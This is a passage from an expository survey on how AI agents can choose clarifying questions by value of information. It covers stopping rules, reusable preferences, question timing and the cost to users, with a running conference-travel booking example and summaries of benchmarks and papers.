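*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies the idea to tasks with many steps. The agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each situation, but has only upper and lower bounds on how much the user values each situation. It can ask whether a value is above the middle of its range, and either answer halves the range. One method asks about the situation with the widest range. A better method multiplies the width of each range by how often the situation would come up, under either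 the agent's current plan or the alternative plan that could outperform it by the most. It then asks about the situation with the highest result, so it never asks about a situation that neither plan reaches, even if its value is very uncertain.

On 20 small random tasks, each with 50 unknown values, this method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 68% of the original uncertainty about the user's values still remaining. Asking about the widest range left only 16% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger task, which shared computing resources between two servers, the better method asked about 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action. This is strong evidence that an agent can plan well without knowing most of what a user wants. It is weaker evidence about people, because a program supplied all the answers without errors, and users are unlikely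 to answer 100 questions before a conference trip.

An agent that relies on worst cases can also waste questions on preferences that hardly anyone has. If it can't rule out that the researcher hates aisle seats, it gives that possibility as much weight as any other. Regan and Boutilier point out that relying on worst cases also provides a guarantee. If the maximum regret is 10, no other plan could beat the agent's by more than 10, whatever her preferences are. A calculation based on a prior can't guarantee this if the prior is wrong.

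### Choosing several questions

An agent that asks in advance usually has several questions to ask, and it can't just add up their values. "May I go over $1,200?" and "Is your budget a hard limit?" might each be worth 1.3 alone, but the second adds almost nothing after the first. The simplest remedy is to choose greedily. The agent picks the best question, recalculates the value of the others, and repeats until none is worth asking.

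Greedy choice fails when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent can book a cheap apartment, but the researcher would have to collect the key from a lockbox after midnight and share a bathroom. She has a 50% chance of minding each of these, independently. The apartment is worth 6 more to her than a hotel if she minds neither, and 8 less if she minds at least one. If the agent learns only that she accepts one of them, the apartment's expected utility relative to the hotel is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, so the agent would still book the hotel. Since neither answer alone would change the booking, a greedy agent asks nothing. But asking both questions is worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 subtracted for asking them.

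*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives a more elaborate example of the same problem. A user strongly likes two neighbouring outcomes in a ring of six, but the system doesn't know which two. It can choose a gamble that gives one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal chances, or a safe option worth about 0.75. If one question reveals that she likes a particular outcome, the best gamble is worth about 0.73, still less than the safe option. Two or three questions identify the pair, and the right gamble is then worth about 0.95. Each question reduces the total value by 0.02, so the whole series is worth asking, but a greedy system never starts it because the first question alone wouldn't make any gamble better than the safe option.

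Boutilier treats the interview itself as a planning problem and values each question partly for the questions it makes possible. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state is the user's utility function. The program does most of the computing before the interview begins. The results were preliminary, and the approximations were so crude that the program often got stuck in loops or asked questions that made no sense.

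Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a further step never grows as the agent learns more. In problems with this property, a greedy agent that adapts to what it observes is guaranteed to be competitive with the best possible policy. Overlapping questions, like the two about the budget, tend to have diminishing returns. The lockbox and bathroom questions don't, because the bathroom question becomes valuable only after the researcher has accepted the lockbox. An agent can look for such cases by checking whether a tempting option depends on several conditions at once.

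The net value also depends on whether the agent fixes the whole list at the start. If it sends both apartment questions together, the net value is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If it asks about the bathroom only after she accepts the lockbox, the expected burden on her falls to 0.75 and the net value rises to 0.75. However, she can answer a fixed list in one go, without waiting for the agent between questions. A form with a branch ("if yes, would you also share a bathroom?") gives her most of both benefits. Better still, the agent could describe the apartment and ask whether she would stay there, which has a net value of 1 if this question is no harder to answer than the others.

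*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) shows that, under very general assumptions, the options with the highest value of information in a multiple-choice question are the ones the agent should offer if the user were about to take her favourite. Each added option brings less benefit than the one before, so a greedy search works well. A card with four options should therefore offer trips that suit different travellers, such as the cheapest, the most flexible and the one with the best arrival time. The agent would learn little from offering four cheap flights an hour apart. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) also studies questions that ask the user to choose among possible decisions.

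### REVOIR

These older methods need a list of outcomes and numbers for their utilities. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in September 2026 by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), replaces them with judgments from a language model. The method, REVOIR, needs no training and repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several guesses at what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. The ratings, scaled to add up to one, serve as probabilities.
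2. It proposes actions and scores each against every guess. The best weighted average, minus the cost of acting, is the value of acting now.
3. It proposes questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the answer that such a user would give, revises the probabilities, chooses an action and scores it. The average score, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply, is the value of asking.
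4. If the best question is worth more than acting now, it asks that question and returns to the first step with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

This is the earlier formula with P(c) set to 1, because REVOIR decides about a request it has already received. To use it for the conference trip, the agent would also have to estimate how likely each circumstance is and rely on the model's scores, which only roughly measure how much the researcher would like or hate a result.

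Nguyen-Hien's team tested REVOIR on a household benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). An agent prepares breakfast in a text-based simulation for one of 16 invented people, each played by a language model. There are eight tasks, such as making an omelette. Each person has about 14 preferences, of which five or six apply to a given task, and small programs check whether the agent has satisfied them. Some preferences are conditional, such as using the espresso machine if there is one and making pour-over coffee if not. Most objects have a 70% chance of appearing in the simulation, so these conditions affect what the agent should do.

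Patel and colleagues also trained an agent for the task. A teacher model with access to the user's preferences showed what to do, and the agent learned to ask questions whose answers would have helped it predict the teacher's choice. This agent satisfied 44% of the applicable preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56% for people it had no information about, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It reached 59% for people whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt, an easier test. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six percentage points.

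Part of this lead comes from the examples in the prompt, which showed REVOIR what other people in the benchmark liked. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of preferences, roughly the same as the agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. This is perhaps the clearest evidence for choosing questions by value of information. Even the best version left more than 40% of preferences unsatisfied, although it used Llama 3.1, a model far behind current ones.

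The test is unusually close to asking in advance because REVOIR had to finish all its questions before it started making breakfast, while the agents it was compared with could ask as they worked. But the test doesn't show whether people can answer questions about situations they have only imagined, because the simulated users had a written list of preferences to consult.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave agents ambiguous factual questions and compared standard REVOIR, which uses value of information, with a version that uses information gain. The second version sought only to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, both versions produced answers of similar quality when the first reply ended the conversation, but the information-gain version asked more questions. With a small Llama model, the information-gain version asked up to nine questions without scoring above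 0.54 out of 1, while standard REVOIR reached 0.55 with fewer than six. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer was no substitute for calculating the value of information. At higher reasoning settings, it asked very few questions and seemed to spend the extra effort on composing its answer.

REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, since corrections also provide information. A researcher who is asleep can't correct the agent, so it has more reason to ask her questions in advance. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would miss the apartment unless one of its proposed questions happened to mention both the lockbox and the bathroom.

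### How well current models choose

Without such calculations, an agent's questions depend on what the model thinks to ask. In November 2026, *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues) measured how well current models do this. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts that the records lack, such as that one vehicle must be back by 10:00.

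The benchmark is useful because a mathematical solver determines how much each hidden fact matters. It looks for the plan that loses least in the worse of two cases, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. This is minimax regret applied to a single fact. If the same plan is best in both cases, the agent gains nothing by knowing the fact. In one task, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers a candy maker's best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price could not have recovered any of the money. A change in the price of maltose does alter the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

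The value of a fact can depend on what else the agent knows, as with the apartment. In a door-to-door ride task, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference on its own, but changes the best plan when combined with the other hidden facts. The 10:00 return matters a lot when the agent knows only the records, but very little once it has learned everything else.

Tang's team paired many of the important facts with "twins", similar facts about other objects that don't change the best plan. For example, a second vehicle's 10:40 return deadline sounds as important as the first vehicle's deadline, but the best plan is the same with or without it. An agent that thinks about its plan should learn the important facts more often than their twins.

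The three models that asked questions regularly, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins before submitting a plan. A fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing. On the 17 largest tasks for which the solver could value every fact exactly, the preference for important facts disappeared. Asking more questions evidently didn't make up for choosing them poorly, since GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 per task there and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

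When facts were hidden, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had every fact from the start. The models made up some of the difference after the operator rejected their plans. An agent working overnight gets no such feedback, so it depends on its first plan.

The benchmark was harder than ordinary conversation because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. Asking "Is there anything else I should know?" revealed nothing, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the broken truck. The hidden facts were already true and mostly concerned the current state of the world, not preferences. The results are therefore evidence about whether models can tell which answers would change a plan, but only indirect evidence about hypothetical questions on what a user would want.

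To see how people reply, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks. The participants had notes with the hidden facts and could see whether each plan would work. Their replies were about a third shorter than those of an ordinary simulated operator. The largest difference was in replies to wrong plans. In 43% of these, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would fix it, while the simulated operator withheld the fact in only 7%. The researchers then built a simulator to imitate the human replies, and it withheld the fact in 48%.

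With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, 49% of first plans were infeasible when a language model played the operator, compared with 33% when a person did. After revisions, the shares fell to 6% with the language model and 8% with the person. A test with simulated users can therefore make an agent look worse at the start and better at the end than it would with people. REVOIR's results on ADAPT also come from simulated users, so they may not carry over exactly to real users.

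Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its solver to rank possible questions as well as to make plans, but they haven't tested this. An agent that books conference trips has no exact solver, but it could draft the booking it would make after each possible answer and drop any question whose answers all lead to the same booking.

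## How many questions are worth asking

An agent should keep asking as long as the best remaining question is worth more than it costs the user. After each answer, it updates its probabilities and values the remaining questions again. In symbols, it continues while

max over q of [VoI(q) − c(q)] > 0

where VoI(q) is the value of information of question q and c(q) is its question cost. Of the three questions about the conference trip, only the one about going over budget passes, so the agent would ask it and stop.

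*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this rule on language-model agents. Like REVOIR, its method estimates a question's value by having the model simulate the user's answers. The paper compares this method with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence in its best guess reaches a threshold, such as 90%.

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes. One test combined guessing an animal, where a right answer was worth 1, with diagnosing an illness, where it was worth 10. Suppose a question would raise the chance of being right from 80% to 90% in either task. The question is worth 0.1 in the game and 1 in the diagnosis, so if asking it carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent should ask it only in the diagnosis. A single threshold would treat both cases the same. In the combined test, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, the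 stopping rule achieved a utility of 14.14, and the best threshold achieved 11.49. Across all the tests, the stopping rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question. If the tenth question annoys the user more than the first, the penalty should increase with each question, and the agent should stop asking sooner.

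### When one answer changes nothing

An agent that looks only one question ahead can stop too early, as with the lockbox and bathroom questions about the cheap apartment. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proves that the value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns, even in simple probabilistic models.

This can also happen with two answers about the same thing. Suppose a hotel site is certain to require the researcher's passport number, and the utilities and error rate are the same as before. A single yes still wouldn't justify entering the number, so the first question seems worthless.

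After two independent yeses, the chance that she objects would fall to about 1.2%, and entering the number would have an expected utility of 2.5. She would say yes twice 41% of the time, so the pair of questions is worth about 1.03. Asking each question lowers utility by 0.5, which leaves a net value of about 0.03. If the agent asks the second question only after a yes to the first, the expected loss from asking falls from 1 to 0.75, and the net value rises to about 0.28.

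The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent, which they won't be if the agent repeats the same question, because a researcher who misread it once may misread it again. The agent could instead ask whether she would rather lose the room than have it enter the number.

*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives a similar example with noisy measurements. Each measurement adds more than the last until the third, but the first isn't worth taking on its own, so an algorithm that considers one measurement at a time takes none.

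The obvious remedy is to estimate the value of groups of questions before stopping, as *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) proposes for diagnostic systems. Thirty draft questions form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, which would take a lot of computation to evaluate if a language model had to simulate every answer. An agent could reduce this by checking only groups whose questions all bear on the same option, such as the apartment.

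### How many answers it takes to identify a user

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible preference profiles, so an agent needs about log₂ N questions to distinguish N equally likely profiles, even if every answer is accurate. Ten independent yes-or-no preferences give 1,024 possible profiles and require ten questions. If the agent knows that users fall into eight types, each of which specifies all ten preferences, three questions are enough, because log₂ 8 = 3. The saving comes from what the agent knows about other people, and it disappears for a user who fits none of the types.

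Some types of user are usually more common than others, which lowers the average number of questions needed. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) states the general result that the average number of yes-or-no questions can't be lower than the entropy of the distribution. Suppose 65% of travellers belong to one type and 5% to each of the other seven. The entropy is about 1.9 bits, and the best strategy takes two questions on average. The first question is whether the user belongs to the common type. If she doesn't, the agent needs two or three more. The paper also notes that the best questions can be very complex. In this example, a later question might have to be as strange as "Are you either a night-train enthusiast or someone who never checks a bag?"

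A multiple-choice question can provide more information than a yes-or-no question. An answer chosen from four options provides at most two bits, so five such questions could cover ten yes-or-no preferences if each option combined two of them. This may not be any easier for the user than answering ten yes-or-no questions.

Mistakes raise the number. If people answer each question correctly nine times in ten, ten answers are all correct only 35% of the time. Asking about each preference three times and taking the majority raises this to 75%, but requires thirty answers and independent errors. Cleverer questioning can do better. The limit depends on the channel capacity, a measure of how much information gets through despite the errors, which also appears in the formulas of *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2019). At this error rate, a yes-or-no answer conveys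 at most

1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

where H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a 10% chance. Identifying all ten preferences reliably would therefore take about 19 answers or more, and identifying one of eight types about six.

These figures are for learning the whole profile. An agent that only has to book a good trip can stop asking questions much earlier, as Regan and Boutilier's program did.

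### Preferences the agent can use again

The seat question wasn't worth asking for one trip, but an agent that remembers the answer can use it on every later flight. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, call the problem of choosing such questions Active Preference Acquisition (APA). They define the value of learning a preference m as

Σ E[gain from knowing m in task k] − C(m)

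where the sum runs over the future tasks k. C(m) covers the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing the fact, and the user pays it only once. If each relevant task brings the same gain g, the question pays for itself when

expected number of relevant tasks > C/g

Asking the seat question subtracts 0.5 once and adds an expected 0.475 per trip. The result is a net loss of 0.025 over one trip, but a net gain from the second trip on, reaching 4 × 0.475 − 0.5 = 1.4 over four. The original passport question, about a site that has only a 2% chance of requiring the number, adds an expected 0.05 per trip. It would take more than ten trips to produce a net gain, and by then the researcher may have changed her mind.

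An agent that considers only the current task would never ask the seat question, however often she travelled. Waiting until the preference becomes relevant doesn't help, because the benefit for that one flight is still too small to justify asking.

To estimate a question's value, the APA method has a language model list preferences that the agent doesn't know and predict how often each kind of task will come up. For three sample tasks of each kind, a program calculates how much the agent's choice would improve if it knew the preference, averaged over the possible answers. The program weights these gains by the expected number of tasks and subtracts the effort the question takes. The agent then asks the question with the highest net value per unit of effort and recalculates after the answer, since knowing the user's cabin class may make her seat preference less useful to know. It stops when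 no question has a positive net value or when it reaches the effort limit for that task.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ActiveWebPref, a benchmark they built with simulated users. Each user has 27 attributes, about half of them unknown to the agent at first, and up to 20 future tasks such as booking flights, choosing restaurants and arranging meetings. Some attributes, such as a favourite colour, don't affect any task. The simulated users answer permitted questions accurately but refuse to disclose very sensitive facts, and a refused question still takes effort. Because the program has access to the hidden preferences, it can calculate each task's utility exactly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

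Across 20 tasks, 576 of the missing preferences were worth the effort of asking about and fit within the effort limit. Of these, 198 (34.4%) were worth asking about only because the agent could reuse the answer. The current-task rule acquired 5.1% of the 198, and APA acquired 80.3%.

A high share isn't the goal in itself, however. A planner that knew the hidden answers and the future tasks acquired only 44.9% of them and ended up with a higher net utility than APA. The results for all 180 test users over ten tasks show how much APA still asked unnecessarily:

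| What the agent asked about | Questions per user | Utility of the tasks | Utility after question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Everything it was permitted to ask | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Whatever a language model ranked as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Preferences worth their cost for the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Preferences worth their cost over future tasks (APA) | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
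| The best choice with knowledge of the answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking about everything improved the task results by a total of 0.97 over asking nothing, but the penalties for asking the questions totaled 2.35, so asking nothing scored better overall. This result depends heavily on the penalties, which the researchers assigned without measuring them with people. If the penalties had been less than about two-fifths as large, asking about everything would have scored better. The language model's ranking did badly because it included every unknown attribute that had no effect on any task.

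APA's lead over the current-task rule was small and not quite statistically significant over ten tasks, but it grew with the number of tasks. Among the 120 users who had at least one preference worth asking about only because the answer could be reused, APA led by 0.26 over 20 tasks, which was statistically significant. Predicting each user's future tasks brought no measurable benefit, since APA did just as well when it assumed that all 16 kinds of task were equally common. That may be because the benchmark's tasks were so regular. A real assistant would have to make a rougher guess about whether the researcher will fly again, and her answers would be less precise.

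### What questions cost people

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis expressed their preferences for an assistive robot in three ways. Rating the settings in a questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and describing what they wanted by voice or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. In the third method, they compared pairs of settings until the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then, participants had completed only about 41 comparisons and were severely tired. One participant's fatigue lasted long enough to affect their ratings of the next method.

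People with paralysis may tire sooner than other users, so 41 comparisons isn't a general limit. The experiment still shows that the form of the questions can matter more than the number of preferences the agent wants to learn. It also suggests that treating every question as an equal burden on the user is too simple for long interviews.

Answering even two questions can lead users to check an agent's recommendation less carefully without noticing. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of recommendations that broke an explicit requirement, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%, so the lighter checking wasn't all harmful. But an agent that counts only the seconds spent answering will underestimate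 the downside of its questions if the researcher then misses a mistake in her booking. The experiment didn't vary the number of questions, so it doesn't show whether ten would make people check even less.

There is much less evidence on skipped questions, careless answers and abandonment. Zheng and colleagues paid participants to complete a session with a fixed number of questions, whereas people who only want a hotel room can close the window. A developer could learn a good deal by recording where users skip a question, start choosing the first option every time, or leave.

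### Whether more questions improve the result

The best evidence from real users comes from Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. They recruited 960 people online. Each participant started with a request, such as what to cook for dinner or a picture of a video-game hero. A model had already generated 20 texts or 40 images for that request. Participants chose between two of these at a time, and the system used their earlier choices to select the next pair. The system then picked one text or image for them, which they compared with the model's ordinary response.

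Among people who followed their own tastes, a random pick from the dinner suggestions beat the ordinary response 43.8% of the time. The system's pick won 79.2% of the time after five comparisons and 85.8% after ten. The first five comparisons added about seven percentage points each, and the next five added just over one each. For images, a random pick won 42.3% of the time, and the system's pick won 79.8% after ten comparisons and 82.4% after twenty, so the last ten added only about a quarter of a point each. The standard errors are three to four points, so some of the later gains could be due to chance.

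This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but for an easy kind of question. Participants compared finished texts or pictures and didn't have to imagine a situation such as a missed connection. The sessions took about seven and a half minutes on average. The system also chose from a fixed set of responses, while an agent working overnight may encounter something that nobody put on the list.

Results from experiments with simulated users are less clear-cut. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handle vague requests to shops and airlines. A second model could ask the user questions after the agent had used a tool. The success rate was about 15% without questions, and allowing two didn't raise it. Intermediate limits raised it to over 21%. Gains continued up to about 16 questions, after which the rate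 levelled off or fell. They suggest that further questions filled the conversation with material that distracted the agent.

The quality of the questions also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter model without special training asked 2.7 questions per task and lowered the success rate from 15.4% to 11.9%. A much smaller model trained to ask informative questions asked 1.3 per task and raised the rate to 17.8%. The test had only 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, so a difference of two or three points represents a handful of tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found a similar result in software engineering, where a small trained model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It describes a good question as one that the user can realistically answer and whose answer affects whether the task succeeds.

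*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) found no overall gain from letting an agent ask more questions. The agent questioned a simulated developer about what a program should do, and a language model then wrote the requirements in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The agent asked about 2.6 questions on average when allowed up to three, and about 7 when allowed up to ten.

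With GPT-5.6 writing the requirements, 59.3% were correct without questions and 65.6% with a limit of either three or ten questions. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure rose from 59.8% to 64.6% with either limit. With Claude Sonnet 5, it was 63.5% without questions, 64.0% with up to three and 60.3% with up to ten. None of these changes was statistically conclusive. The effect of allowing more questions may also depend on task difficulty, since GPT-5.6 did better on hard tasks and worse on easy ones with the higher limit.

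The simulated developer had the correct solution and never got tired, so fatigue can't explain the result. Allaham and colleagues found that useful answers could get lost when the model turned them into formal requirements. When limited to three questions, the agent used all three in over three-quarters of the tasks, so it evidently had more to ask, but a model's readiness to ask another question is a poor sign that the answer will help.

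*PrefDisco* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.445 between how many questions models asked simulated users and how well their responses matched the users' preferences. This correlation is moderate and doesn't show that making a given model ask more would help. In 29% of the combinations of model and task, responses personalised after asking questions matched the user's preferences less well than responses that weren't personalised.

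### A reasonable number

For a single task, the evidence favours about two to ten questions. Pădurean's participants got most of the benefit from five to ten comparisons, and Chajewska's system needed an average of about two to nine answers from medical records. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed its system five questions per simulated user. The evidence for asking many more than ten is weak. It comes mainly from Deng's experiment, which used simulated users and set only a maximum number of questions.

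The number of questions worth asking varies widely with the task and the user. For a researcher's single conference trip, the agent might ask only about the budget. If she flies every month, it becomes worthwhile to ask about her seat preference too. If she is sending the agent to book travel for forty colleagues, a mistake would do much more harm, so ten minutes of questions would be justified. The agent might need to ask fewer questions if her preferences resemble those of other travellers, and more if her answers are often wrong.

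An agent can combine the stopping rule with a cap on the number of questions, as Dong and colleagues do in their algorithm. The cap protects the user when the agent overestimates the value of its questions, which the experiments suggest is common. If the researcher has the patience for three questions tonight, the agent should ask at most three, and stop after one if the other two aren't worth her time.

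## What to ask before the task and what to leave until later

The agent doesn't have to ask every useful question before the task begins. The researcher could answer some at breakfast, or at two in the morning if her phone wakes her. An early answer can prevent wasted work or a purchase that the agent can't return. But in the evening the agent doesn't know which circumstances will arise, so some of the questions it asks then will turn out to be unnecessary.

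As before, asking in the evening has a net value of P × G − c, where P is the chance that the circumstance arises, G the improvement from having an answer, and c the question cost. If the agent waits, it troubles her only if the circumstance arises. However, she may not reply in time, and the agent may already have done things that her answer can't undo. Let r be the chance that she replies in time and s the share of the improvement that is still available. Waiting has a net value of

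P × r × (s × G − c)

if the question is as much trouble then as it would have been earlier, and a message she doesn't see is no trouble at all.

Asking in the evening about the site with a 2% chance of requiring a passport number had a net value of −0.45. If the agent waits until a site requires the number and she is certain to reply, the net value is 0.02 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.04, so the question becomes barely worth asking. Asking about going over budget had a net value of 1.3 in the evening. Waiting would raise that to 0.3 × (6 − 0.5) = 1.65 if she were certain to reply, but it is better only if the chance of a timely reply exceeds about 79%, which it won't while she is asleep.

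These figures assume that the delay itself does no harm (s = 1). On many tasks it does.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from delay on 84 tasks, each with at least one missing detail. The tasks came from three benchmarks covering short jobs with online tools, office work in a simulated company, and repairs to real software. Three models attempted all the tasks and a fourth attempted only the jobs with online tools, in more than 6,000 runs altogether.

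In some runs the agent had the complete request from the start, and in others it never received the missing detail. In the rest, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied the detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions that the same model typically took with the complete request. The agents could not ask for the detail.

Gulati and colleagues expected the value of a detail to fall as the agent commits itself. If C(t) is the share of the work up to time t that depends on the missing detail, then

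value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Suppose the agent gains 10 units of value by learning at the start that the researcher wants to arrive the night before her talk. If it learns this when 60% of its work already depends on a morning arrival, the information is worth at most 4 units, and maybe less, because the agent also has to reconcile the new plan with the old one.

They predicted that commitment would rise quickly when the goal is unclear, because nearly every action depends on the goal. They expected it to rise more slowly when the agent lacks an input, such as a file's location, because fewer steps need that input and the agent can often find it on its own. The experiments measured success rather than commitment, so they test this prediction but not the bound. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, which is too strict for a refundable booking.

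The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Goal, office work | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Goal, software repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
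| Input, online tools | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Input, software repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, online tools | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Constraint, software repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The effect is clearest for goals in the jobs with online tools. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as those that knew it from the start, while agents that never learned it succeeded 40% of the time. Learning it at 30% gave only about a quarter of that benefit. These jobs took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first action, or the second in the longest jobs. An agent could apparently take a quick look around before asking about the goal, but could not do much more without losing most of the benefit.

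Missing inputs hurt results more gradually. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an input is worth supplying until about halfway through a task. The evidence is weak for tasks with online tools, where the difference at the halfway point (0.36 against 0.33) amounts to about one case in 28.

Results were mixed for constraints (rules and limits such as the researcher's $1,200). In the jobs with online tools, even knowing the constraint from the start didn't help, so its timing couldn't matter. In software repair, success fell from 0.81 to 0.68 as agents received the constraint later, but stayed above the 0.56 for agents that never received it.

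In the software repairs, learning the goal 90% of the way through the task still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any detail supplied after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. In the office work, the timing of the goal made no clear difference, and the agents failed most tasks even with the complete request. The evidence for a steep early decline therefore comes from one benchmark and only 18 combinations of task and model.

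Delay also wasted effort. In the office work, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from zero at 10% to about 22% at 90%. Some of these actions may still have taught the agent something useful.

All the messages contained true facts that belonged in the request, whereas the researcher's answer about an imagined $1,290 fare might be mistaken, and the agent might never need it. The experiment is good evidence that agents should settle the goal before they do much work, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from asking hypothetical questions early.

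### Making questions part of the plan

*Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, an automated planning paper by Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, argues against asking all the questions before the task starts. It gives the example of a guide who proposes climbing a hill for the view, notices that the tourist looks tired, and suggests a café instead. An interview before the tour would have missed the tiredness. The paper adds that a separate interview isn't always possible or welcome.

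Their method treats each question as an action with a cost, which the agent may take only when it is relevant. The plan is a tree that branches on the answers. A guide might visit the cathedral with everyone, then ask whether the tourist likes being outdoors, and go on to the park or the museum accordingly. The planner scores the whole tree by adding up, over every type of user x,

utility of the outcome for x − cost of the actions − cost of the questions

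where the costs include only the actions and questions on the branch that x would follow. A question that matters to one kind of tourist is therefore no burden to another whose branch never reaches it.

The model represents uncertainty about the user, but not about events such as a flight selling out. It also gives every type of user equal weight and assumes that the user is available to answer. An agent with an overnight job could adapt the model by adding branches for such events, then ask in the evening only the questions that might come up after the researcher has gone to bed. Leaving the other questions until later may also get better answers, since people sometimes judge real options more accurately than imagined ones.

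### Why a fixed list can fail on long tasks

An agent that asks all its questions in the evening has to handle everything else alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove how badly this can go when mistakes are irreparable. Their agent faces T situations in a row. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent never observes this chance. Its regret is

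∏ μₜ(mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(agent's action)

where μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation t. The products run over all T situations, so each is the chance of getting through the whole task safely.

The agent can learn from similar cases, because copying what the mentor did in another situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L. Even so, if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows. In the worst case, then, a perfectly safe mentor would avoid catastrophe and the agent almost certainly would not. The theorem holds even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will face.

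The proof divides the situations into many kinds, and knowing the right action for one kind doesn't help the agent choose in the others. Suppose there are a million situations of 10,000 kinds, with two possible actions and L = 1. A thousand questions cover at most a tenth of the kinds. The agent has to guess in the remaining situations and makes about 450,000 mistakes. In the paper's construction, each mistake has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding one altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

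The same reasoning should apply to questions asked beforehand, because each answer still covers only one kind of situation. No finite list of questions can guarantee safety on an indefinitely long task if new and unrelated situations keep arising.

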